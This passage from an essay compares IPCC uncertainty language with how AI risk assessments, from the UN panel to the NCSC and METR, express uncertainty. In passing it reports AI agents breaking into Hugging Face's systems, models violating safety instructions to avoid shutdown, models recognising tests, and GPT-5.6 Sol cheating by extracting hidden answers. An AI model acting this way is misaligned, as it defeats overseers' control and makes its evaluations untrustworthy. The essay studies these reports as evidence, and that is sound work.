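The experts on these panels mostly knew about the danger from other sources. A panel without such experts could easily have missed it. The sample is small, but it suggests that giving only a likely range, even with a written caveat, is a poor way to communicate a severe risk.

Suppose a port authority is planning a sea wall for 2100 and assumes very high emissions. If it had only the likely range, it would probably build for a rise of about 1 m. That may be sensible if it can cheaply raise the wall later. According to the IPCC's 2019 ocean report, people planning easily adapted investments often prefer the likely range, while those responsible for critical infrastructure also consider rises above it. But the likely range doesn't show how much higher a rise they should consider.

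Adding a low-confidence upper case gives the port a second figure to plan with. It could build the wall for 1 m on foundations strong enough for 2 m, measure the sea level, and raise the wall if necessary. The Sixth Assessment supports such staged plans with a graph of when the sea might pass each level from 0.5 to 2 m. But the port can't do an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. If the stronger foundations cost €2 million and would save €30 million if the wall had to be raised, they are worth buying when the chance of having to raise it exceeds about 7%, but the IPCC gives no probability to compare with that threshold.

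One wide probability distribution, which supporters of a single scale want, would supply it. But the port's decision could then depend on how much weight the authors give each method, and the evidence barely constrains that weight. In an invented example, ordinary ice models give a 3% chance that the port will have to raise the wall, and a model with cliff instability gives 40%. If the authors give the instability model a weight of 5%, the combined chance is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 5%, and the port does not buy the foundations. If they give it a weight of 20%, the chance is about 10%, and the port buys them.

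Combining the methods can also produce a misleading median. For the year 2300 under very high emissions, projections that allow for cliff instability give a sea level rise of 9.5 to 16.2 m, and the other methods give 1.7 to 6.3 m. If the two groups were weighted equally, the median would probably fall between these ranges, at a level that is unlikely under either group.

Supporters of a single scale can reply, as EFSA does, that the port's decision will imply some weight anyway, and that glaciologists can choose that weight better than port engineers. This is a good argument when the port must make one irreversible decision. If the port can be built in stages, the exact probability matters much less, and the separate upper case shows planners what to prepare for and which process to watch. Hill's decision model would also let the port rely on less well-supported projections only where the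 stakes justify it.

American planners have tried several versions of these formats:

- California's 2018 guidance recommends the 83rd percentile where people can tolerate risk, and a separate extreme scenario without a probability where they can tolerate hardly any.
- New Jersey's panel combined several distributions much as the IPCC later did, and labelled the upper values as having a "<17% chance" of being exceeded.
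- Maryland's authors kept the projections with cliff instability out of their main table. An early draft had put both sets in tables, and the authors worried that readers would not notice the difference in confidence.

Kopp and colleagues also cite a 2023 global survey by Hirschfeld and colleagues, which found that planners use widely varying projections. Some variation is reasonable, since a power station needs a larger margin of safety than a footpath. It becomes a problem when two towns use different projections only because their consultants interpret "likely" differently.

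The Sixth Assessment gives an upper case only for low and very high emissions, because the literature supported low-confidence projections only at those two levels. Current policies lead to emissions between them. The unstable processes seem to add relatively little at low emissions, but nobody yet knows at what level they become important, so the many planners who assume an intermediate path have a likely range but no upper case.

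### Does "low confidence" invite readers to dismiss an outcome?

Critics can reasonably object that a planner who sees "low confidence" beside "2 m" will disregard the figure. The authors Janzwood interviewed expected government delegates to ask why they were being told about low-confidence findings at all. In ordinary English, having low confidence in a forecast means not believing it, and a council with a tight budget has a motive to read the label that way.

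The limited evidence on how such outcomes are used in practice is mixed. In 2017, a United States government task force set its highest sea-level scenario for this century at 2.5 m. It lowered this to 2 m in light of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment, but the new figure is still far above the likely range. ICCI's *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*, a briefing by a network that campaigns on ice loss, says that extreme loss from Antarctica "could lead to 2 meters" of sea-level rise by 2100, without mentioning low confidence. Its readers may think the figure is better supported than it is.

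Omitting the outcome would be worse, as the newspaper reports of 2007 showed. The Sixth Assessment put the low-confidence projections in its main tables and graphs because users seemed to have overlooked the written caveat in the Fifth. Nobody has shown that this works better. Kopp and colleagues call it an open empirical question, and *Communicating projection uncertainty and ambiguity in sea-level assessment* (2022), an earlier version of their paper, describes the research on such formats as "limited and not systematic".

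Better wording might make readers less likely to dismiss a severe outcome, without hiding that the evidence is weak. Authors could apply the confidence rating to the claim they are sure of, by writing that current evidence does not exclude a sea-level rise approaching 2 m by 2100 under very high emissions (high confidence). They could then add that the probability of such a rise is unknown because researchers disagree about whether ice cliffs would collapse. The drawbacks are that evidence also fails to exclude many other outcomes, and that "high confidence" next to 2 m could alarm hurried readers as much as "low confidence" reassures them. Authors would have to name the process that could produce the outcome and explain why they chose 2 m instead of 1.5 or 3.

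## How AI risk assessments express uncertainty now

Authors who assess AI risks also have to describe severe outcomes they understand poorly, and they too write that something "cannot be ruled out". Most have no agreed scale for how probable an outcome is or how good the evidence is. British government intelligence analysts do give their terms fixed ranges of probability, but those ranges differ from the IPCC's.

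### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is AI's nearest equivalent to an IPCC report. The 30 nations that attended the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 commissioned it. The first edition, written by 96 experts under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared on 29 January 2025. His team published two shorter updates that autumn and a second full edition in February 2026.

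More than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists, senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts, and the writers decided which comments to accept. Governments had no line-by-line session like the IPCC's. The disclaimer says the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the Chair or any individual writer or adviser, so readers can't tell how many of the writers would agree that an outcome is "likely".

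Bengio and colleagues write that some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, now have robust empirical evidence, while the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. They also identify gaps in the evidence in each section. But where they explain their scope, process and evidence at the front of the report, they don't give "likely" a probability range or define levels for the strength of evidence.

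Three of their findings show how much the meaning of "likely" can vary:

- Across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, the share of people using AI is likely still below 10%.
- General-purpose AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks.
- Risk management measures will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents.

The finding about adoption resembles an IPCC finding because it gives a limit for a quantity that researchers could measure. The finding about automation has no date and no threshold for "a wide range", so nobody could say exactly when it had come true. The finding about incidents would be correct if a single incident occurred, and Bengio and colleagues already describe criminals using AI in cyberattacks. The probability of that finding must therefore be close to 100%, far higher than most readers would infer from "likely".

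Bengio and colleagues say more about the evidence on jobs than about the probability of job losses. They report no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. They add that some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others argue that automation "could" significantly reduce employment and wages. Computer Weekly's account of the report used "would" instead of "could". The journalist may have been summarising a different passage, but the difference shows how easily a hedge without a fixed meaning can become a stronger claim.

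The finding about future progress is even harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. These possibilities cover almost everything that could happen. The finding would be correct whether their probabilities were 5, 90 and 5% or 45, 10 and 45%, but a government would prepare very differently in the two cases.

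Under criterion A of the IPCC's guidance, authors who don't know the direction of a change explain what determines it. Bengio and colleagues do the same, writing that shortages of data or energy could slow progress and that AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it. They also write that most experts expect AI to keep improving, which makes a complete halt seem less probable, but they don't say by how much.

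The 2026 edition includes more specific predictions than the first. Bengio and colleagues added capability forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which range from stagnation to acceleration. The scenarios illustrate what could happen and aren't necessarily equally likely. The capability forecasts don't predict harm, which also depends on how people use the systems and how others respond.

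### What the two editions report about loss of control

The 2025 and 2026 executive summaries describe the possibility of losing control of AI systems differently. The 2025 summary reported a broad consensus that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause this. It gave no probability for the next several years, but described expert opinion as ranging from "implausible" to "likely".

In the 2026 executive summary, Bengio and colleagues state without qualification that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". IPCC authors may omit qualifiers only when a finding is beyond doubt. But in the same paragraph, Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This also weakens the evidence that current systems lack those capabilities, and readers can't tell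 how much the writers allowed for it.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a second international body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, its 40 members must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and may also publish thematic briefs. The UN doesn't review or approve their findings. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

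The General Assembly gave the members of the UN's AI panel no rules on uncertainty terms and few other rules. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. A plenary of member governments decides the IPCC's rules of procedure, but the new panel's leaders have to write their own. Guterres told the members at their first meeting in March 2026 that they had a few months to establish working methods and deliver an assessment (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The IPCC, by contrast, had no common guidance on uncertainty for its first twelve years.

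The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, has neither a likelihood scale nor a confidence scale. The panel's members declare "a broad consensus" on the whole report and add that none of them is expected to endorse every point. IPCC authors rate agreement for each finding, but readers of this report can't tell a conclusion that all 40 members accept from one that several of them doubt.

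The most serious warning in the executive summary is that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" could mean a probability of 1% or 60%. The surrounding text does describe the evidence. For example, the members report that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Readers can tell that part of the evidence is experimental, but not how far the members think it applies outside the laboratory.

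A separate section lists areas where the members can't yet draw "confident scientific conclusions". They write that studies show AI lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology and chemistry, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. In IPCC terms, they know the direction of change but not its size. The section gives only examples, so readers can't assume the members are confident about everything it leaves out.

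The report also contains conflicting evidence about AI's effects on workers. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The UN Scientific Panel on AI treats this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects in different countries. Part of the difference could also come from what the researchers measured, because the American figure is for young workers in exposed occupations and the Danish result is described more generally. IPCC authors would have had to rate the evidence and agreement, which would have shown how well supported the panel's explanation is.

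Elsewhere the members explain a disagreement well. They cite a survey in which economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters predicted US productivity growth. Most of the disagreement remained when the experts assumed the same pace of AI progress, so they differed mainly over how the economy would respond, which no confidence term could have conveyed. The central forecast is less clear, because the main text gives 1.2% a year by 2030 as AI's contribution to productivity, while a footnote gives the same figure as overall productivity growth.

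The report's announcement omitted some of these reservations. In a statement published by the United Nations, Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, said AI could displace workers and widen inequality where institutions and skills were lacking. He called such realities "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". According to the report, current research doesn't allow a clear conclusion about what form the labour-market effects will take.

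### The panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Scientific Panel on AI made this the subject of its first thematic brief. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but also doesn't treat uncertainty about one as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. This guards against reading a lack of knowledge as a statement about probability, a mistake the IPCC's guidance also tries to prevent.

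The press release gives two explanations of the incident. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The other, which the panel calls "more insidious and grave", is that agents may pick up their own goals from current training methods and then hide what they do. "Default" suggests that the first explanation is better supported, and "grave" describes how serious the second would be if true, but the release doesn't compare their probabilities. Both could be true, so a reader can't treat support for one as evidence against the other.

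The brief and the *International AI Safety Report* also define loss of control differently. The UN Scientific Panel on AI defines it as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. An agent that ignores instructions for a weekend before engineers shut it down might meet the first definition but not the second. Even if both documents used "unlikely" for the same probability range, they could be giving probabilities for different events.

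### The British probability yardstick

The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has published two assessments of how AI affects cyber attacks, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. Both use the official probability yardstick of British intelligence assessment and include a copy of it. The table compares the yardstick with the IPCC's scale.

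| British term | British range | Nearest IPCC term | IPCC range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
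| Remote chance | 0–5% | Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |

The two ranges for "likely" overlap only from 66% to 75%. An outcome with a 60% chance is "likely" on the NCSC's scale but only "more likely than not" on the IPCC's. An outcome with an 85% chance is "highly likely" on the NCSC's scale and "likely" on the IPCC's. The difference is greater for "unlikely", which includes a 5% chance on the IPCC's scale but not on the NCSC's.

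The British ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks the probability is 77% has to round it to "likely" or "highly likely". The terms also don't form matching pairs as the IPCC's do. An outcome with a 60% probability is "likely", but the 40% chance that it won't happen is a "realistic possibility" rather than "unlikely".

In the 2025 assessment, NCSC analysts judged that AI would almost certainly continue to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, but that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35%, high enough that a bank or hospital might want to prepare. A reader who assumed the IPCC's scale could have taken the word to mean a chance as low as 1%.

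A forecast like this can also be checked, but not from a single case. Even if the Hugging Face breach counts as a fully automated advanced attack, it wouldn't prove the analysts wrong, because events with a probability of about 30% should happen about three times in ten. Researchers would have to collect many forecasts labelled "unlikely" and count how often the events occurred. They would also need a stricter definition of "advanced".

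The NCSC tells readers much less about the evidence. British analysts can rate their confidence separately, as American analysts can under Intelligence Community Directive 203, but the NCSC's published judgements on AI use only probability terms. The NCSC also draws on classified intelligence, so outsiders can't check all the evidence behind a judgement. In the *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, readers can look up the studies but have to guess the probability.

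### What developers mean by "cannot rule out"

International assessments depend partly on what AI companies disclose. The UN Scientific Panel on AI notes that government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share, and that companies define their own risk thresholds. A company's wording can therefore end up in an international report.

This happened with biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they hadn't excluded the possibility that the models could help novices develop such weapons. They describe this in three ways:

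- Testing "could not rule out" that the models could "meaningfully help" novices.
- Developers "could not exclude" that the models could assist novices.
- Developers were "unable to confidently rule out" that the models could assist them.

The last version suggests that a company might have thought such help was improbable but lacked the evidence to be sure. The other two could also come from a company that thought it quite probable. Only the first requires the help to be meaningful, so a model that explained one laboratory term to a novice might satisfy the second and third. None of the versions gives the probability that anyone will build a weapon, which also depends on materials, skills and intentions.

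In August 2026, OpenAI used the same phrase when it said it "cannot rule out" a critical cyber capability in its model GPT-6 Astra. "Critical" is OpenAI's label for the capabilities it considers most dangerous. As with the IPCC's sea-level projection, the phrase describes the state of the evidence, and readers can infer only that the probability of such a capability was above zero.

They can't tell how good the evidence was either. OpenAI might have done few tests, or many that showed the model was close to the threshold. More testing would settle the matter in the first case, while the second would already be a strong warning. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as having reached the critical level. This shows that "cannot rule out" shouldn't be read as "improbable", though it doesn't show that the probability had been high in August.

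The phrase "can't rule out" is more useful for deciding when to act. A company that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a dangerous capability doesn't need to estimate a probability first, and it treats weak evidence as a reason for caution. The phrase is much less useful to a government comparing several risks, because it would apply to almost any capability that nobody has tested properly.

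### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rated overall alignment risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend. In September, the company rated misalignment risk as "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. Both ratings sound more like probabilities than "cannot rule out" does, but neither includes a number.

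Risk normally combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a rating of "low" could describe a 5% chance of minor damage or a much smaller chance of a catastrophe. Readers can't use the IPCC's ranges to tell which is meant, because "very unlikely" on that scale allows a probability of up to 10%, and few people would call a 10% chance of catastrophe a very low risk.

The ratings also don't show how strong the evidence is. Suppose a company tests two models and both behave well, but the second often recognises that it is being tested. The company could give both the same rating, even though the second model's results are less reliable. Or it could raise the second model's rating to allow for the weaker evidence, much as IPCC authors weakened "very likely" to "likely" when they doubted their climate models. The rating would then combine probability and strength of evidence, and readers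 couldn't separate the two.

The change from "very low" to "low" is ambiguous for the same reason. It could mean that Anthropic thought Opus 5.5 was more likely to cause harm, that it expected more severe harm, or that it trusted its tests less. The July rating was also for "overall alignment risk", while the September rating was for "misalignment risk". Unless both cover the same kinds of harm over the same period, readers can't treat the change as a measured increase in risk.

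## Should international AI assessments use both scales?

The UN's AI panel published its preliminary report without a likelihood or confidence scale, but it still has time to adopt one before its first comprehensive report, which the UN expects in 2027. The panel's members write their own working methods, so they could choose a vocabulary without waiting for governments to agree on it.

International AI assessments can draw on several years of advice about what an AI panel should copy from the IPCC. Most of that advice concerns membership, speed and the role of governments, and little of it covers uncertainty terms. The arguments about the terms mostly come from the climate debate or from general risk science. The experiments on how readers interpret the terms used climate and intelligence reports, so they don't show how officials would read an AI assessment.

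### What the proposals for an AI panel say about uncertainty

The idea of an "IPCC for AI" is older than the UN panel. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* called for an independent, expert-led body to tell governments what AI can do and make evidence-based predictions about what is coming. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI that could be modeled on the IPCC and the scientific panels on biodiversity and the ozone layer. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* opposed the idea and called the IPCC's reports "supposedly authoritative".

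That dispute is about the institution, and a body can use the IPCC's terms without copying its structure. Canada's national climate assessment, Canada's Changing Climate Report, uses the same terms as the IPCC's Fifth Assessment, according to its *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*.

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Stanford researcher Bommasani (2025) draws lessons from the IPCC and argues that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should organise scientific consensus on AI policy. He writes that when IPCC authors can't reach consensus, they use standard terms tied to likelihood scales so that the report reflects their disagreement honestly.

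An AI panel that relied on this summary would misuse likelihood terms, which don't measure disagreement. If the panel wrote "likely" to mean that most of its members accepted a finding, it would confuse likelihood with confidence, which the IPCC's scales are meant to separate.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommends that the panel's annual report include "all credible positions on an issue", partly to show readers the underlying uncertainty. It also proposes letting a council of 40 governments add dissenting footnotes, or change the wording by a two-thirds majority. Governments could have used that majority to weaken "likely" to "possible" against the experts' wishes, but the UN panel has no such step.

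In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) also warn that involving policymakers in drafting can dilute the findings, particularly when authors assign likelihoods to future scenarios. They recommend a slower UN report written with governments and a separate annual report on advanced AI led by independent scientists. Their reasoning suggests that probabilities would be safer in the annual report.

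Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) had similar concerns. They liked how the IPCC combines results from independently developed models, but thought its consensus procedure had exposed it to influence from governments with an interest in low risk estimates. They expected AI developers to have the same interest. They also repeated a claim from the climate debate that the IPCC has understated climate change, which critics such as Pielke dispute.

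*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), a risk science paper, comes closest to offering a two-layer scheme designed for AI. It adapts Aven's approach to the testing of AI models. An evaluator who can't defend an exact 40% chance that a model gives inaccurate information could instead give a range of 25 to 50%. This means that the evaluator considers an inaccurate answer at least as probable as two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as probable as heads in one toss.

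The evaluator then judges the strength of knowledge separately, to help decision makers choose, for example, whether to gather more data. Even a careful assessment can rest on weak knowledge, so this judgment doesn't rate the quality of the assessment. Testing one model for fairness is much narrower than an international assessment, but the proposal shows that the two layers don't depend on anything specific to climate science.

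The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes two other ways of classifying AI risks. A database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lists 1,600 risks in seven domains, and the European Union's AI Act sorts risks by severity. An official can know a risk's domain and severity without knowing how probable the harm is or how good the evidence is.

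### The four options

The UN panel could choose between four approaches:

- use likelihood and confidence under the IPCC's rules;
- rate evidence and agreement only;
- give numerical probabilities and state the reasons for them;
- adopt no fixed vocabulary yet.

The best reason to adopt both scales is that researchers understand some AI risks much better than others, so two risks could be assigned the same probability on very different evidence. But the IPCC's high-confidence rule would exclude most of the less-studied risks from the likelihood scale, so a panel that followed it would seldom report equal probabilities with different confidence ratings. Both arguments come from the climate debate.

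Evidence and agreement terms would work for almost any finding, including one too vague to be assigned a probability. They would also show how much the members agree on each finding, which the preliminary report doesn't. But "limited evidence, low agreement" could describe an outcome with a probability of 1% or 60%, and a government deciding whether to prepare for it needs to know which.

Numerical probabilities are easier to check in AI than in most of climate science, because many questions about AI capabilities have an answer within a year or two. The panel could compare its probabilities with what happened and correct its methods. This requires questions that somebody can settle, and many that governments ask about AI, such as whether it will cause "catastrophic outcomes", would need a definition first. People would also repeat the numbers without the reasons behind them.

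The case for waiting is that experts may not yet agree on what counts as good evidence. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) summarise the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences develop, in which the earliest phase has many competing theories and no agreed ground rules. They don't assign AI to that phase, but they write that scientists have no consensus on what AI is or what impact it can have. An economist and a computer scientist on the same panel might therefore mean quite different things by "robust evidence".

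Authors would still use uncertainty terms while they waited, though. The *International AI Safety Report* uses "likely" in varied ways, and a standard would be harder to introduce after several editions had used such terms loosely.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

One of the best-studied questions in AI risk is whether language models help untrained people with dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that model the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use language models without safety filters as well as the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

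Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if language models had doubled the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the effect was positive at 85.5%.

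An assessor who had only the interval could get almost the same figure, assuming that the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

1. The natural logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.30 and 0.96, and their midpoint is 0.33.
2. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is 1.26 ÷ 3.92, or about 0.32.
3. A ratio of 1 means no effect. Its logarithm is zero, which is about one standard deviation below the midpoint.
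4. About 85% of the bell curve lies above that point.

A probability of 85% is "likely" on the IPCC's scale, but this figure comes from an unplanned analysis of one trial, which was run at a single site with models that are now old. Earlier laboratory studies were short or had no more than ten participants. Participants with language models were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but those results come from the same people, so they aren't independent evidence.

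The trial's results also conflict with the predictions of experts and experienced forecasters, who had expected success rates of 12% without language models and 27% with them. An assessment team would probably rate this as limited evidence with low agreement, or give it low confidence at most, so under the IPCC's high-confidence rule it could not write "likely". The table shows how a panel might report the finding under each option, using an invented range of 60 to 85%.

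| Option | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Both scales, IPCC rules | Mid-2025 language models helped novices with typical laboratory tasks (low confidence) |
| Evidence and agreement only | Mid-2025 language models may have helped novices with typical laboratory tasks (limited evidence, low agreement) |
| Probability with reasons | There is a 60–85% probability that mid-2025 language models helped novices with typical laboratory tasks. The main doubts concern the single trial and the unplanned analysis |
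| No fixed vocabulary | In one trial, few novices completed the core tasks with or without language models, but a later analysis suggested some benefit |

The third version gives a government the most information. A hurried reader of the first could conclude that the models probably didn't help, although the only available estimate suggests they probably did. A panel could also relax the IPCC's rule and write "likely, but limited evidence" to keep both pieces of information.

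By the calculation above, the same trial gives about a 13% probability that language models more than doubled success at a typical task, which is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. This finding may matter more to a government. The panel would have to name the analysis behind either term, as Janzwood recommends for climate findings. In the core tasks, fewer people succeeded with language models than without, yet the pooled analysis gives a 78% probability that the models helped there too.

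All of these claims concern models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk, because newer models make fewer errors in biology and people are becoming more skilled at using them. An official reading the panel's report in 2027 will want to know about that year's models. The trial is not direct evidence about those models, however the panel words its findings, so the panel would have to give a separate, less certain finding for them.

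### A measurement that depends on how testers count cheating

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

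The result depends on how METR counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Estimate is beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. The interval in the first row, 5 to 40 hours, covers only the uncertainty that remains after METR has decided to count cheating as failure. The choice of scoring method is a case of structural uncertainty, which a statistical interval leaves out. Both of the other estimates lie outside the interval, so it doesn't justify writing that the time horizon is "extremely likely" to be between 5 and 40 hours.

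Under the IPCC's rules, a panel could not attach a likelihood term to any of the three intervals. It could make a weaker claim, such as that the time horizon is more than 5 hours, which fits all three. Even that claim depends on METR having caught the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success and makes the model look more capable than it is.

METR also fell back on a more general claim, that the model's abilities in software and research tasks were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on test scores that OpenAI had shared. IPCC authors do much the same when they report a direction of change because they can't defend a range.

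Rating evidence and agreement would work less well here. "Low agreement" suggests that experts disagree, but the three estimates come from one team and one set of test runs. Readers would learn more from a sentence explaining that the result depends on how cheating is treated.

Averaging the three estimates would be a mistake, even for a panel that preferred numerical probabilities, because they measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model can do within the rules of a task, while counting it as success also includes tasks on which the model may simply have found the answer. EFSA's requirement to define the question first would help more than any uncertainty term, because the panel would have to decide which ability to report.

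### Forecasts on which experts disagree

Experts disagree widely about advanced AI, including the chance of losing control of it. The UN Scientific Panel on AI reports that economic forecasts also differ, because forecasters make different assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create.

Suppose a panel asks 20 experts for the probability that a particular kind of AI system will exist by 2035. Ten answer 10% and ten answer 70%. The average is 40%, which the IPCC would call "about as likely as not", although none of the experts believes that. With limited evidence and low agreement, the IPCC's rules would allow the panel to use only the summary terms for evidence and agreement, not a likelihood term.

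Evidence and agreement terms are most useful here, because the disagreement is the main thing a government should know. But "low agreement" could mean either 20 evenly spread answers or two opposing groups. The panel could instead report that half the experts gave 10% and half gave 70%, and explain which assumptions divide them. This would also improve on Morse and colleagues' proposal to include all credible positions, because a list without the number of experts behind each position could give one expert's view the same prominence as a view held by 19.

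Even if experts agreed, their forecasts might not be strong evidence. In the survey that accompanied the laboratory trial, forecasters expected language models to more than double the success rate, and they also overestimated how many people would succeed without the models. One survey can't show how well experts forecast AI's effects in general, but it suggests that a panel should be wary of many IPCC authors' rule that "limited evidence, high agreement" becomes "medium confidence". If experts agree mainly because they have read the same few studies, their agreement adds little to the evidence from those studies.

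Supporters of numerical probabilities could reply that a panel can test forecasters and give more weight to those who do well, as risk analysts do. This should work for questions such as next year's test scores. It is less helpful for an unprecedented event such as a severe loss of control, because people who are good at forecasting test scores may not be good at forecasting such an event.

Bommasani rejects the objection that AI researchers disagree too much to reach consensus. He doesn't expect them to agree on everything, but a panel could ask about narrower claims. Experts who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe may still agree that no current method reliably prevents AI agents from violating instructions. The panel could report high agreement on that claim and low agreement on the probability of a catastrophe.

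### Where AI differs from climate

The evidence on AI goes out of date much faster than the evidence on climate. An IPCC report typically takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues. According to a study cited by the UN Scientific Panel on AI, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would be 3.3 to 8 times as long by the next annual report. In an earlier evaluation, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about four times as long.

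A finding about "current AI systems" applies to different systems every few months, and evidence about the old systems may be of little use in assessing the new ones. A well-supported rating can therefore become wrong without anyone having made a mistake. By contrast, the equilibrium climate sensitivity that the IPCC estimated in 2021 is the same quantity it estimated in 1990.

AI assessments also have fewer independent sources, and studies that look separate can involve the same organisations. One of the laboratory trial's senior authors works at METR. Two of the trial's funders, including the industry-led Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, although funders had no authority over the design. An assessor therefore shouldn't count the trial and METR's tests as evidence from unconnected groups, though these links don't suggest that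 the results are wrong.

Developers control much of the information an assessment would need. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It also says the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Pouget and colleagues point out that companies' commercial and legal interests could influence which data they share. If companies publish reassuring results more readily than worrying ones, a panel could see many consistent studies and rate the evidence too highly.

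Unlike the climate, AI models can also respond to being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. The model's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. This makes a confidence scale harder to use, because a long series of clean test results would normally raise confidence but might mean either that a model is safe or that it recognises the tests.

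AI outcomes depend heavily on what people decide. Climate outcomes do too, so the IPCC gives separate projections for different emissions paths. An AI panel could likewise state the conditions behind its findings. For example, the laboratory trial used models without safety filters, so any finding from it should be reported with that condition. A probability that novices will misuse a model means little unless readers know whether the developer has added safeguards and who has access.

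Stating the conditions for a forecast also protects the panel's record. If the panel warns that a model is likely to cause harm and the developer then restricts access, the harm may never occur. Critics could call the warning wrong, unless the panel had said that harm was likely if access was not restricted.

### Design choices for an AI vocabulary

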